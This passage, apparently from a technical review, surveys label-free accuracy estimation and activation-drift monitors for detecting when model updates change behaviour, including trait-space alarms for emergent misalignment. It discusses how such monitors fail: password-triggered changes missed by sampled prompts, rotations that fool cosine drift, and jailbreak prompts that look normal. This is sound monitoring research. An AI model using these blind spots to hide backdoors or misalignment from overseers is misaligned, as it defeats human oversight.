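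In *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift*, Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) tested how well the Fréchet distance tracks accuracy. The share of the variation in accuracy explained by a straight line (R²) averaged 0.87 on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, but only 0.07 on Office-31, where the shift is between photographs of office objects from different sources. One likely reason is that corruptions vary in severity, and a heavier blur both moves the activations further and makes the picture harder to recognise, whereas a change of camera or background has no such scale. The Office-31 figure is also rough because the dataset has only six pairs of training and test sources.

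Garg and colleagues saw a similar failure when they predicted accuracy from the drop in average confidence. They fitted the line on familiar kinds of object and applied it to new kinds. Fitting reduced the error from 24.4 points to 13.3, but ATC had an error of 10.2 points without any fitting.

A much larger collection of past shifts seems to help. In *Learning to Evaluate*, Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network, MetaEvaluator, to predict accuracy from the Fréchet, sliced Wasserstein and Mahalanobis distances, the last of which gives weight to unusual inputs. Their main language task was turning questions into SQL database queries. The training data came from 30,000 target sets of 10,000 examples each, across many models. To handle a new model, they run it on some of the labelled sets and adjust only a short vector of settings for that model within MetaEvaluator.

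On five open language models that were not in the training pool, MetaEvaluator's estimates were off by 3.7 points on average. An older method that predicts accuracy from feature distance was off by 12.0, and ATC by 17.7. Averaging the model's scores on the most similar labelled datasets was off by 9.7, so access to similar datasets doesn't explain most of the improvement.

ATC did almost as badly in their image tests. Its error was 17.5 points, several times what Garg and colleagues found on most datasets, so harder shifts or a set-up less favourable to ATC may explain part of the gap.

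Pham and colleagues also tested models whose activations they couldn't read. They used BERT to turn the text of each model's answers into vectors and measured the distances between them. The errors were 4.5 points for GPT-5.1, 4.9 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for Gemini 3 Pro. These aren't the same models as the ones whose activations were read, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that using activations made the estimates more accurate by about a point at most.

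SQL is unusually well suited to this method because the researchers could generate a query first and then have a model write questions that the query answers. Millions of labels therefore cost under $1,000. Few chatbot requests can be written by starting from the right answer. Even an average error of 3.7 points is too large for a developer who needs to detect a five-point fall.

### Gradient-based scores

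When developers train a model, they calculate a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change in weights that would reduce the model's error fastest. GdScore, a method by Xie and colleagues, uses the size of this gradient on new data as a sign of how badly the model fits that data, and it needs no real labels.

1. Run the classifier on the deployment inputs. Where its confidence is above 0.5, treat its own answer as the label. Otherwise, pick a label at random.
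2. Calculate the average gradient for the weights of the last layer, using these stand-in labels.
3. Measure the size of that gradient. A larger value should mean lower accuracy.

For a single input with last-layer activation z, the gradient for the weights of class k is (p_k − y_k) × z, where p_k is the classifier's probability for that class and y_k is 1 for the stand-in label and 0 otherwise. An input therefore contributes almost nothing when its stand-in label is the classifier's own answer with a probability of 0.99, but it usually contributes a lot when the label is random. GdScore thus depends on both confidence and activations. Like confidence alone, it makes a confidently wrong classifier look accurate, because the gradient is small.

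On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, R² between GdScore and accuracy was above 0.99. On Office-31 it was 0.61, far better than the Fréchet distance but about the same as ATC. For one network on Office-31, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 reduced R² from 0.67 to 0.13. The analyst still needs labelled shifted datasets to convert GdScore, which is the size of a gradient, into an accuracy percentage. All of Xie and colleagues' tests used image classifiers with a fixed list of answers.

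### Testing for a fall beyond a set margin

In *Suitability Filter*, Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025) used label-free estimates to decide whether a classifier's accuracy on a user's data is acceptably close to its accuracy on the evaluation data.

They compute twelve signals for every input, all from the classifier's final outputs. Five describe the probabilities: the highest one, their spread, their entropy (a measure of uncertainty), the ratio of the top two, and the total held by the top tenth of classes. Four describe the raw scores, or logits: their mean, maximum and spread, and the gap between the top two. The other three are the loss if the predicted answer were right, the difference between that loss and the loss for the runner-up, and energy, which summarizes all the logits. The framework accepts any signal that predicts whether an answer is right, so a developer could add signals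 taken from activations.

A logistic regression then converts the twelve signals into a probability that the answer is correct, and averaging these probabilities over a dataset gives an estimated accuracy. Pouget and colleagues train the regression on labelled data separate from the evaluation data.

The last step is a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to check that a new treatment isn't worse than an old one by more than a margin m. Unlike an ordinary test, which assumes that nothing has changed, this one assumes that accuracy has fallen by more than m. The filter returns "suitable" if the test rejects this assumption and "inconclusive" otherwise. Too little data therefore leads to an "inconclusive" result instead of false reassurance.

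Suppose the estimated accuracies are 88% and 85%, the margin is five points, and the probabilities in each set have a standard deviation of 25 points. The estimated fall is three points, which is two points less than the margin. With 1,000 inputs in each set, the standard error of the difference is 1.12 points, so this two-point gap is 2/1.12 = 1.79 standard errors. The usual 5% test requires 1.65, so the filter returns "suitable". With 400 inputs in each set, the same gap is only 1.13 standard errors, and the filter returns "inconclusive".

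The 5% limit on wrong approvals holds only if the estimated probabilities are calibrated on both datasets. Pouget and colleagues note that no guarantee is possible without this calibration, as the impossibility result implies. Calibrating within each group can be enough if every group in deployment also appeared in the original data. In the opening example, an estimator that gave summaries a 95% chance of being right and tax calculations a 60% chance would correctly estimate 74% accuracy on the new mix.

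For other cases, they suggest labelling a small sample of deployment data and correcting the margin by the estimator's error. If the estimator is accurate on the evaluation data but gives 85% on deployment data when the score on the labelled sample is 81%, the five-point margin shrinks to one. An estimated fall of three points then no longer passes, which is right because the true fall is seven.

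They tested the filter on FMoW (land use in satellite images), RxRx1 (images of genetically altered cells) and the CivilComments toxicity data. The margin was zero, so a classifier was suitable only if it did at least as well on the user's data. They didn't apply the correction for calibration. "Same source" below means the user's data came from the original source, though often from a subgroup where accuracy differed.

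| Dataset | User data | Right decisions | Worse results wrongly passed | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FMoW | Same source | 81.8% | 2.7% | 0.969 |
| FMoW | Shifted | 91.9% | 1.8% | 0.965 |
| RxRx1 | Same source | 100% | 0% | 1.000 |
| RxRx1 | Shifted | 97.5% | 3.1% | 0.997 |
| CivilComments | Same source | 93.3% | 0.2% | 0.997 |

The fourth column, which Pouget and colleagues call the false positive rate, shows how often the filter missed a decline in accuracy, not how often it raised a false alarm. In 8,400 FMoW experiments where a classifier's accuracy had fallen by more than three points, the filter never passed the classifier. These experiments are not fully independent, because all the FMoW tests reuse the same 46 sets of user data and three trained models.

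False alarms are more frequent if a developer treats "inconclusive" as an alert. About three quarters of the shifted FMoW comparisons involved a real decline. Combined with the rates in the table, this implies that the filter returned "inconclusive" for roughly a quarter of the comparisons where accuracy had stayed the same or improved. In most of these, accuracy had probably changed little, because the filter always approved the model when accuracy was more than six points better. A margin above zero would make it easier to approve a model that is only as good as before.

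### Tests based on disagreement between models

Other tests use several models to detect harmful covariate shift, a change in inputs that lowers performance. The simplest version trains two models on the same data with different random starting points. The two should agree when the training data determine the answer, but they often disagree otherwise because their answers are guesses. Under suitable calibration, the rate of disagreement equals the error rate.

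A 2022 test by Ginsberg and colleagues trains extra classifiers to agree with the original on familiar data and disagree with it on new data, much like the critic behind the disagreement discrepancy. The test raises an alert if they can disagree much more on deployment inputs than on a fresh sample of familiar ones, because the training data then no longer determine the answers.

With few inputs, a test for harmful shift usually raises no alarm, while the Suitability Filter gives no approval, because the test requires evidence of harm and the filter requires evidence of suitability. The filter fails when the model is confidently wrong, while comparing models for disagreement fails when they all make the same mistake. In Garg and colleagues' tests, estimating error from the disagreement of two models was off by 17.9 points on the Amazon reviews, against 1.6 for ATC. Training a second large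 language model for the comparison would also take a great deal of compute, although training small classifiers on the activations would take little.

### What carries over to language models

Most of these methods need a fixed list of possible answers. But a language model can express a correct answer in many ways, so its probability for the next token reflects wording as well as knowledge. The evidence is best where researchers have restricted the model to a few answers.

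Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, gave four models rows from 31 data tables, written out as text, and asked multiple-choice questions such as whether a patient has diabetes. The models had seen no examples of the task. The researchers expanded the set to 316 tasks by hiding other columns and asking the models to predict those.

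The spread of the model's predicted probabilities across unlabelled rows was the best simple predictor of its performance. A model that gives nearly the same probability to every patient probably can't tell them apart. On the original 31 tasks, this spread explained 60.5% of the variation in GPT-4o's performance, but only 27.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o-mini's AUROC averaged 0.72 over all 316 tasks and 0.84 over those with a spread of at least 0.4. Ren and colleagues recommend using the spread to screen tasks, but say it doesn't replace validation on labelled data.

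Asking the model to rate its own ability worked less well. For GPT-4o, the ratings were somewhat related to performance, but for the smaller models they were almost unrelated. Success on other columns of the same table was also a poor guide. For GPT-4o-mini, only 19% of the variation in performance was between tables, and the rest was between tasks on the same table. A good evaluation score on one question about a set of patients is therefore weak evidence that the model will do well on another question about them.

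The pattern that predicted success also differed between models. GPT-4o-mini did best when its probabilities clustered near 0 and 1, while Llama did best when its probabilities were spread widely. A developer who fits an estimator to one model would probably need to refit it after switching to another.

A second model can provide information that the first one lacks. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, use CLIP, a general model trained on pictures and their captions, to help estimate the accuracy of specialised image classifiers. They rescale CLIP's probabilities to match the classifier's, combine the two with more weight on whichever is more confident, and measure how well the classifier agrees with the combination. They then apply a threshold, chosen as in ATC, to this measure of agreement to estimate accuracy.

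The average error over 18 groups of test data was 6.53 points, against 6.72 for the best competing method. When Li and colleagues replaced CLIP's answers with random ones, the error rose only to 8.10 points, still slightly below ATC's 8.45, so CLIP contributed less than one might expect. They leave language to future work. A developer could use a stronger language model in the same way to assess a weaker one, but would need some labels to find out how often both make the same mistake.

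The most direct evidence about activations concerns individual answers. *Circe* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of method for telling Llama 3 8B's right answers from its wrong ones. ITI and MIND are probes trained on labelled activations, which come from the answer options of the TruthfulQA benchmark for ITI and from Wikipedia text for MIND. The other methods compute a formula from the activations without training a classifier. CoE-R and CoE-C measure how far the activation vector moves, and how sharply it turns, from layer to layer. The Circe method adds the average probability of the answer's tokens and a measure of how consistently the parts of successive layers push the vector in the same direction. The figures are AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

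| Method | Trained on labelled activations | TruthfulQA | GSM8K (maths) | MATH | MMLU (knowledge) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ITI | Yes | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| MIND | Yes | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| CoE-R | No | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| CoE-C | No | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Circe | No | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.66 |

The trained probes stayed near chance on the new tasks. ITI failed even on TruthfulQA, whose questions it had seen, because it was trained on prewritten answers and tested on the model's own. Similarly, the probe described earlier did poorly when it was trained on one set of mathematics problems and tested on another.

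The comparison somewhat favours Circe. Miao and colleagues chose the weights of its three parts using labelled questions from the same benchmarks, separately for each kind of task, while the probes were tested on unfamiliar data. CoE-R and CoE-C were not tuned this way and still did better than the probes on every benchmark, although CoE-C beat ITI by less than 0.03 on MMLU.

Ranking answers is also easier than estimating a score, because a method can rank most right answers above most wrong ones on each benchmark and still need a different cut-off for each. When Miao and colleagues mixed an easy mathematics benchmark with a hard one, Circe reached 0.83 for Llama 3 8B, which suggests that its values are at least partly comparable across sources. To build an estimator, a developer could replace confidence with Circe in the ATC procedure and check the results against labels from several real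 shifts.

### Safety results that these methods can't estimate

These methods can estimate safety results such as a content filter's accuracy, because accuracy is an average over inputs that each have a right answer. Many safety claims don't take this form.

Resistance to jailbreaks depends on how the model handles the worst prompts an attacker can find. Pouget and colleagues' method assumes that users supply representative data, and they exclude worst-case performance and adversarial users from its scope. An attacker can search for prompts on which the model complies while its outputs look normal.

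Tests for dangerous capabilities have a similar problem. When testers report that a model can't help design a weapon, they mean that it fails even when skilled people try to draw the ability out. Ordinary users' requests aren't attempts of this kind, so the model's confidence in answering them can't be used to estimate what it could do with better prompting.

Rates of rare harm are averages, but an error of several points is far too large for them, as it was with the bounds. Confidence is also the wrong signal, because it indicates whether an answer is likely to be correct, not whether it is harmful. A model can give accurate instructions for a crime, or tell a deliberate lie, with high confidence at every token. A developer would need a signal trained on examples of harm, and the near-chance results for ITI and MIND are a reason to doubt that it would keep working on new kinds of request.

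## How is a change in the model itself detected?

Comparing two versions of a model on the same prompts avoids the baseline difference between evaluation data and real use, because running an unchanged model twice gives practically the same activations. Interpreting the distance between the two versions' activations is harder, because almost every update changes the activations and most updates are meant to improve the model.

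Comparing activations is worthwhile mainly because it takes less compute than rerunning the old evaluation, which can also detect a change in the model. The model only has to process each prompt, whereas a behavioural test requires it to write an answer and often requires a second model to judge that answer. Comparing activations saves the most compute during training, when a developer may want to check dozens of intermediate versions of the model (checkpoints).

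### Three measures of overall geometry

Let X be a table of the old model's activations, with one row per prompt and one column per coordinate, and let Y be the same table for the new model. The analyst usually centres both tables first by subtracting each column's average.

**Centred kernel alignment (CKA)** compares how the two models relate the prompts to one another. For each model, the analyst computes the dot product of every pair of rows, which measures how similar the model makes those two prompts. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between the two resulting sets of similarities. For centred tables this equals

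CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is between 0 and 1, and 1 − CKA serves as a measure of drift.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) for comparing neural networks that may not share a coordinate system. According to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), CKA correctly matched layers between networks that differed only in their random starting points, while several earlier measures failed. CKA can do this because it is unaffected by rotations of the whole space and changes in overall scale. Centring also makes it unaffected by any shift that is the same for every prompt.

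CKA gives most weight to the directions in which the prompts vary most, because a direction's contribution grows with the square of its variance. It also comes out too high when there are few prompts and many coordinates. With 50 prompts and 4,096 coordinates, two unrelated sets of random noise would have a CKA of about 0.99. A corrected version removes this bias.

**Procrustes distance** measures the difference that remains between two sets of activations after rotating or reflecting one to fit the other as closely as possible. With the activation matrices X and Y centred and scaled so that ‖X‖ = ‖Y‖ = 1, it is the smallest value of ‖XR − Y‖ over all rotations and reflections R. Like CKA, it ignores shifts, rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling, but it gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary little.

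The third measure is the **correlation of pairwise distances**. The analyst calculates the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine of the angle) between the vectors for every pair of prompts in each model, ranks the pairs from closest to furthest, and correlates the two rankings. Drift is 1 minus this correlation. The measure is unaffected by rotations, vector lengths, or any change that preserves the order of the distances. Analysts often don't centre the vectors first, in which case a shift common to all prompts affects the result.

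A small example shows how much these differences matter. Suppose a layer has two coordinates. The first is 3 for cooking prompts and −3 for chemistry prompts, and the second is 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones. Four prompts, one for each combination of topic and harmfulness, have the activations (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1).

| Change in the new model | 1 − CKA | Procrustes distance | 1 − rank correlation of distances |
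| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same rotation of every vector | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Doubling of every vector's length | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss of the second coordinate | 0.006 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Addition of 5 to every second coordinate | 0 | 0 | 0.26 |

In the third row, the new model no longer distinguishes harmful from harmless requests at this layer, but CKA barely changes because the topic accounts for 90% of the variance. In the last row, the activations of every request have moved in the harmful direction, but both centred measures show no change. The zeros in the first row can also be misleading. A rotation doesn't affect the model's behaviour if the later layers change to match it, but otherwise those layers would process every vector incorrectly.

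All three measures also depend on which prompts are used. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) notes that a CKA score from a finite sample generally applies only to the inputs in that sample. If an update makes a model misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular password, prompts without the password may not reveal the change.

### The Geometric Canary

In *The Geometric Canary*, Raju (2026) tested these measures as monitors for model change. The first experiment used 23 pairs of open models with 0.14 to 7 billion parameters. Nearly every pair consisted of a base model, trained only to predict text, and the same model after further training to follow instructions. Raju ran four groups of 50 short prompts through both models in each pair and compared the last layer's activations, averaged over the tokens of each prompt. Drift averaged 25.1% by the rank correlation of distances and 12.9% by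 CKA. For the Llama models, the figures were 34.0% and 6.5%.

The two percentages are on different scales, although Raju treats the larger one as a sign of greater sensitivity. In the same paper, heavy random noise gave readings of 71% and 43%, a ratio of about 1.7. The ratio for the model pairs was 1.96, so much of the gap would probably appear for any kind of change.

The two versions of Pythia-1B are both base models, but they differ in whether the developers removed duplicates from the training text. The drift between them was 10.6%, about the same as the 10.9% between Qwen2-0.5B and its instruction-tuned version. Drift of this size therefore doesn't show that anyone has changed how the model is meant to behave.

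Raju attributes the gap between the measures partly to rotation. Raju argues that CKA and Procrustes ignore rotations and so miss some of the reorganisation that training causes, while Raju's own measure, Shesha, is sensitive to them. One version of Shesha is indeed sensitive to rotations. It splits a single model's coordinates into two halves and checks whether both give similar distances between prompts. Rotating the vectors mixes the halves, which can change the result.

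But the drift figures come from a different calculation, the rank correlation between the old and new models' cosine distances. Rotating two vectors together leaves the angle between them unchanged, so rotations don't affect this score or CKA, and the rotation argument can't explain why this score gave larger readings than CKA. Raju's other explanation, that CKA gives too much weight to the directions with the most variance, fits the calculation better.

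A measure of change is useful only if larger readings go with worse performance. To test this, Raju added increasing amounts of random noise to 26 sentence-embedding models and measured how well a simple classifier could still tell positive sentences from negative ones. All three measures tracked the loss of accuracy about equally well, with correlations of 0.927 for the rank correlation of distances, 0.937 for CKA and 0.935 for Procrustes. Results were similar for 15 language models, which Raju also tested by storing the weights less precisely and by making artificial low-rank changes to them (changes confined to a few directions).

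These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because most of the damage was artificial noise. More noise moves the vectors further and destroys more information, so almost any measure that rises with noise will also track the loss of accuracy. A real update can move activations a long way without doing harm. Instruction tuning, which is meant to make models more useful, caused an average drift of 25.1%, while a drift of 21% in the noise tests came with a loss of 2.8 points of accuracy.

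The rank correlation's advantage in early warning is also doubtful. With a 5% alarm threshold for both measures, it detected the noise before CKA in 19 of the 26 models and at the same time in the other 7. But a shared threshold favours whichever measure gives larger numbers. On the low-rank changes, the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was 0.990 for the rank correlation, 0.988 for Procrustes and 0.987 for CKA.

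Raju gives two sets of false-alarm rates, both for changes that reduced accuracy by less than 1%. In the 124 such cases from the low-rank tests, Procrustes raised a false alarm 38.7% of the time and the rank correlation 6.5%. The main discussion of false alarms gives 44% for Procrustes and 7.3% for both CKA and the rank correlation, but doesn't name a separate experiment. Only this second set includes CKA.

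The difference in scale probably explains part of this result too. Procrustes distance grows in proportion to a small disturbance, while the other two measures grow roughly with the square of the disturbance. When Raju doubled a small amount of noise, the Procrustes reading rose from 1.9% to 3.7% and the rank-correlation reading rose from 0.3% to 1.2%. The gap in false alarms might be much smaller if a developer used updates known to be harmless to set a separate threshold for each measure.

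### Drift during real fine-tuning

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) provide a more realistic test in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They taught a small Qwen model 10,000 invented facts about which country a place is in. In one run, the places had realistic names such as "Bergadena", and in another, they had random identifiers. They then checked whether the model could still name the countries of real places that were not in the training data.

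They also measured how far the model's activations for those real places had moved, using the cosine distance between the old and new vectors. They could compare the vectors directly because a fine-tuned model starts with the original model's coordinate system. In both runs, drift rose to about 5% during the first pass through the data, as the model learned the format of the questions. With random identifiers, drift stayed there, and accuracy on the real places fell by only about 2 points from its peak. With realistic names, drift reached about 11% and accuracy fell by about 10 points.

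In a third run, the training penalised changes in the model's output probabilities. Drift stayed near 5% even with realistic names, and the penalty greatly reduced forgetting. An alarm set at 4% would have gone off in all three runs. The rise from 5% to 11% was the informative signal, and the researchers could recognise it only by comparison with less harmful runs.

### Measuring along chosen directions

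A monitor can also measure movement only along directions that correspond to behaviours of interest. An analyst can find such a direction in the same way as for the simplest evaluation-awareness probe, from the difference between two average activations. Let d be that direction, scaled to length 1, and let h_old and h_new be the two versions' average activations on the same prompts. The reading is

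(h_new − h_old) · d.

In the four-prompt example, adding 5 to every second coordinate gives a reading of 5 along the harmfulness direction, while CKA reports no change.

In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) used such a direction to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The direction ran from the average activation of a base model to that of its instruction-tuned version. On insecure code, the misaligned model's activations were close to the instruction-tuned model's in early layers but moved back towards the base model's in deeper ones. Giordani concludes that the training had eroded the model's earlier alignment instead of teaching it new misbehaviour. The experiment covered only one family of models. It also had no matched control trained on secure code,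 so some of the movement may come from fine-tuning on any code.

### Trait-space monitoring

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, built an alarm from seven directions and tested it on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

1. They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence.
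2. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that encourage it and five that discourage it, and combined each with 30 questions. The difference between the two average activations gave the trait's direction. They did this once, on the original model.
3. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the current checkpoint and averaged the activations at one middle layer. They then measured how far this average had moved along each of the seven directions.
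4. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, converted the seven numbers into an estimated share of misaligned answers. An estimate above 6% raised an alarm.

The researchers trained one random forest for each model. To do this, they fine-tuned the models on insecure code, harmful medical advice, a mixture with some harmful requests, and school mathematics. They then had each checkpoint answer 72 open-ended questions and used GPT-4o to grade the answers. If all 72 answers count, a misalignment rate above 6% means at least five answers were misaligned.

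They then tested the alarm on 468 checkpoints from runs with three other datasets. Of these, 217 were dangerous, meaning more than 6% of their answers were misaligned. The alarm missed four of the dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and flagged five of the 251 safe ones (2.0%). It did worse with other inputs.

| Input to the alarm | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
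| Seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One "evil persona" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Main axis of drift only | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Overall size of the activation shift | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The alarm's accuracy also depended on the prediction method. When the researchers replaced the random forest with ridge regression, which uses a weighted sum of the seven numbers, the alarm missed 16.6% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 21.1% of safe ones.

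The alarm rarely gave advance notice. Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, four set it off before the share of misaligned answers passed 6%, 16 at the same checkpoint, and four later. Its average lead over all 24 was only 0.4 training steps. Its main use is to avoid running a full behavioural test at every checkpoint. It raised five false alarms, all in runs that later became dangerous and none in the 12 that stayed safe.

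### Harmless drift and equal drift

Most of the drift in these experiments was along a single axis, which combined lower harmlessness and helpfulness with more power-seeking and accounted for 78.6% of the variation between the runs used to train the alarm. Two Llama runs moved equally far along this axis, but the one trained on insecure code gave 4.0% misaligned answers and the one trained on subtle misinformation gave 29.2%. Their profiles across the seven traits differed, which distance along the axis doesn't capture.

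As a matched control, Nghiem and colleagues also fine-tuned each model twice on the same 1,000 prompts about extreme sports, once with reckless answers and once with safety-conscious ones. The reckless answers led to misalignment rates between 7.4% and 26.4%, and the safe ones to rates below 0.5%. Yet for Llama, the drift from the safe answers was 72% as large as the drift from the reckless ones. The seven-trait alarm missed 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of the safe ones. It did worst on Qwen, missing four of eight dangerous checkpoints.

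Long training runs cause a similar problem. When the models were fine-tuned for 626 steps on ordinary instructions from Alpaca, none became dangerous, but an alarm based only on the distance along the main axis flagged about 69% of the checkpoints. The researchers largely solved this by adding a long harmless run to the training data and giving the alarm the number of training steps and the average rate of drift. It then flagged none of the Alpaca checkpoints for three models and 2.8% for the fourth, and still caught every dangerous checkpoint in a long run on risky financial advice. A similar alarm that used all seven traits instead of only the main axis flagged 95% of the harmless Llama checkpoints, even though those inputs had worked best for short runs.

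### When the alarm needs recalibration

The low error rates apply to models and training methods close to those used to build the alarm. Nghiem and colleagues built it on training runs that used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights fixed. When they applied it to runs that changed all the weights, it missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. It still ranked checkpoints well, with an AUROC of 0.93, but its estimates were lower for the same level of misalignment. Rewording the prompts that define the traits had a similar but smaller effect, raising the share of missed checkpoints from 1.8% to 8.8%.

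Alarms transferred less predictably to other models. An alarm built on the four smaller models caught every dangerous checkpoint from Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, but missed every one from a Qwen model of the same size. After the researchers rebuilt it with data from that Qwen model, it missed 16.4%.

The alarm also needs examples of the right kind of harm in its training data. That data included bad medical advice, and two of the three test datasets consisted of bad professional advice. In a separate analysis, the researchers rebuilt the alarm using several other datasets and no harmful advice, and it missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints in runs on such advice. When they also removed the extreme-sports data, it missed 68.0%. Three of the four models then had almost no dangerous examples left to train the alarm on.

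In runs where the model was misaligned before fine-tuning began, the alarm never went off, and rebuilding it did not make it reliable. The alarm measures movement from the starting point, and a model that starts out misaligned may not need to move much to remain so. A developer should therefore measure drift from the last version that passed a full evaluation. Measuring it from the previous checkpoint could hide a gradual decline.

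### Ordinary training and concept separation

Training can change safety results even when the data contain nothing harmful. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four open models (1.7 to 8 billion parameters) on mathematics and programming problems. They compared supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked answers, with reinforcement learning, in which a program checks the model's answers and rewards correct ones. They then measured 15 aspects of behaviour, including refusal, truthfulness and sycophancy.

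Supervised fine-tuning changed the scores by an average of 5.0 points, and reinforcement learning by 1.5 points. Supervised fine-tuning improved the scores about as often as it worsened them, so an old safety score may be too high or too low after a developer teaches the model mathematics.

For each of seven concepts, Elcock and colleagues collected examples with and without the behaviour, such as sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies. They measured the distance between the two groups' average activations after training and divided it by the distance before. A ratio below 1 means the averages moved closer together. Across the trained checkpoints, this ratio correlated with the change in behaviour for every concept.

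| Concept | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power-seeking | −0.95 | −0.98 to −0.88 |
| Refusal | +0.81 | +0.54 to +0.92 |
| Self-awareness | +0.81 | +0.60 to +0.93 |
| Sycophancy | −0.78 | −0.91 to −0.49 |
| Stereotypes | +0.69 | +0.38 to +0.88 |
| Corrigibility | +0.65 | +0.29 to +0.85 |
| Coordination with other AI systems | +0.57 | +0.19 to +0.82 |

These correlations are strong for a measure that needs no new labels from the updated model, but their signs differ, so a developer who sees the two groups move closer together needs labelled results from earlier updates to tell whether the behaviour has improved or worsened. The correlations may also overstate how well the ratio would work for a single training method, because supervised fine-tuning changed both activations and behaviour more than reinforcement learning did. That difference alone would produce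 some correlation.

The ratio also doesn't account for the spread within each group. If training shrank every activation by 13%, the ratio would be 0.87, even though the groups would be just as easy to tell apart.

Overall drift was a poor guide to some behaviours during training. Some scores, including one for sycophancy, moved away from their original values early in supervised fine-tuning and later partly recovered, while the activations kept moving further from the original model's throughout. Late in such a run, the old score becomes more accurate again even as measured drift continues to increase.

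### Coverage against relevance

General measures of representation geometry can detect changes that nobody thought to look for, but they also detect many that don't affect the evaluation. Measuring movement only along chosen directions excludes much of this irrelevant change. In Nghiem and colleagues' tests, an alarm based on seven alignment traits missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints, compared with 36.9% for seven style directions, such as humour and formality, and 43.9% for seven random directions, so most of the improvement comes from the choice of directions.

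A monitor that tracks only trait directions may miss other changes. The Qwen model that lost knowledge of which countries real places are in had not necessarily become less honest or more power-seeking, so measurements along those directions might not have changed. For a capability score, it would be better to measure drift on the evaluation's own questions, as Kaplan and colleagues did with the names of real places. After a large update, the developer may also need to recompute the trait directions, since the new model may represent the same trait differently.

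A developer can measure both overall drift and movement along trait directions in the same run of the prompts. If overall drift is larger than in past harmless updates but there is little movement along the trait directions, it makes sense to rerun the capability tests first. Movement along a trait direction is a reason to rerun the related safety test, even when overall drift is small. A behavioural test may then find nothing, as with the reasoning model whose activations drifted long before its answers changed.

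This method is worthwhile only for developers who check many versions, because it must first be calibrated. For each model, Nghiem and colleagues used 156 checkpoints from 12 training runs. At 72 answers per checkpoint, that is about 11,000 answers to generate and grade. A developer who releases one update a month would take 13 years to reach that number by running the same 72-question test on every update.

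## Can activations and outputs move independently?

Some changes shift a model's activations a lot without changing any of its answers. A model can also start giving worse answers while its activations barely move. Measuring activation drift is therefore not enough to tell whether an evaluation result still applies, although follow-up tests can often narrow down the cause.

### Changes that leave every output the same

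Suppose a layer has two coordinates and a prompt has the activation (1, 0). The next step multiplies the coordinates by the readout weights (2, 1) and adds the results to get 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2. If we rotate both the activation and the weights by 90 degrees, the activation becomes (0, 1), the weights become (−1, 2), and the output is still −1 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2. The two activations are perpendicular, so the cosine distance between them is 1, but the model behaves as before. If only the activation had rotated, the output would have fallen to 1.

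Engineers can rotate a whole language model in the same way. A typical block multiplies each activation by input weights, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by output weights. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the new input weights undo the rotation before the nonlinear function and the new output weights restore it afterwards, so the block outputs a rotated version of its original result. LayerNorm, a step in some models that subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates, is an exception because that average depends on the choice of axes. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proves that rotation has the same effect on blocks with attention and RMSNorm, a related step that only rescales vectors. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves that a fully rotated model gives the same outputs as the original for every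 input.

*QuaRot* (2024) rotates a model's activations and weights so that the model can run with 4-bit numbers, which take less memory. The rotation doesn't change the outputs, though rounding to 4 bits can change them slightly. If a provider adopted such a method, a monitor that compared old and new activation vectors directly could report a cosine distance close to 1 at every layer. CKA is unaffected by rotations, so it would show almost no change. Any trait directions computed on the old model would also have to be rotated.

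Other linear changes can also make CKA misleading. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) gives the general rule that any invertible linear change to the activations leaves the readout the same if the weights change to compensate. In the earlier example with four prompts, one coordinate was ±3 for topic and the other ±1 for harmfulness. Tripling the harmfulness coordinate and dividing its readout weight by three has no effect on the output, but 1 − CKA rises to 0.22. Deleting that coordinate is a far more serious change, but it gave a 1 − CKA of only 0.006.

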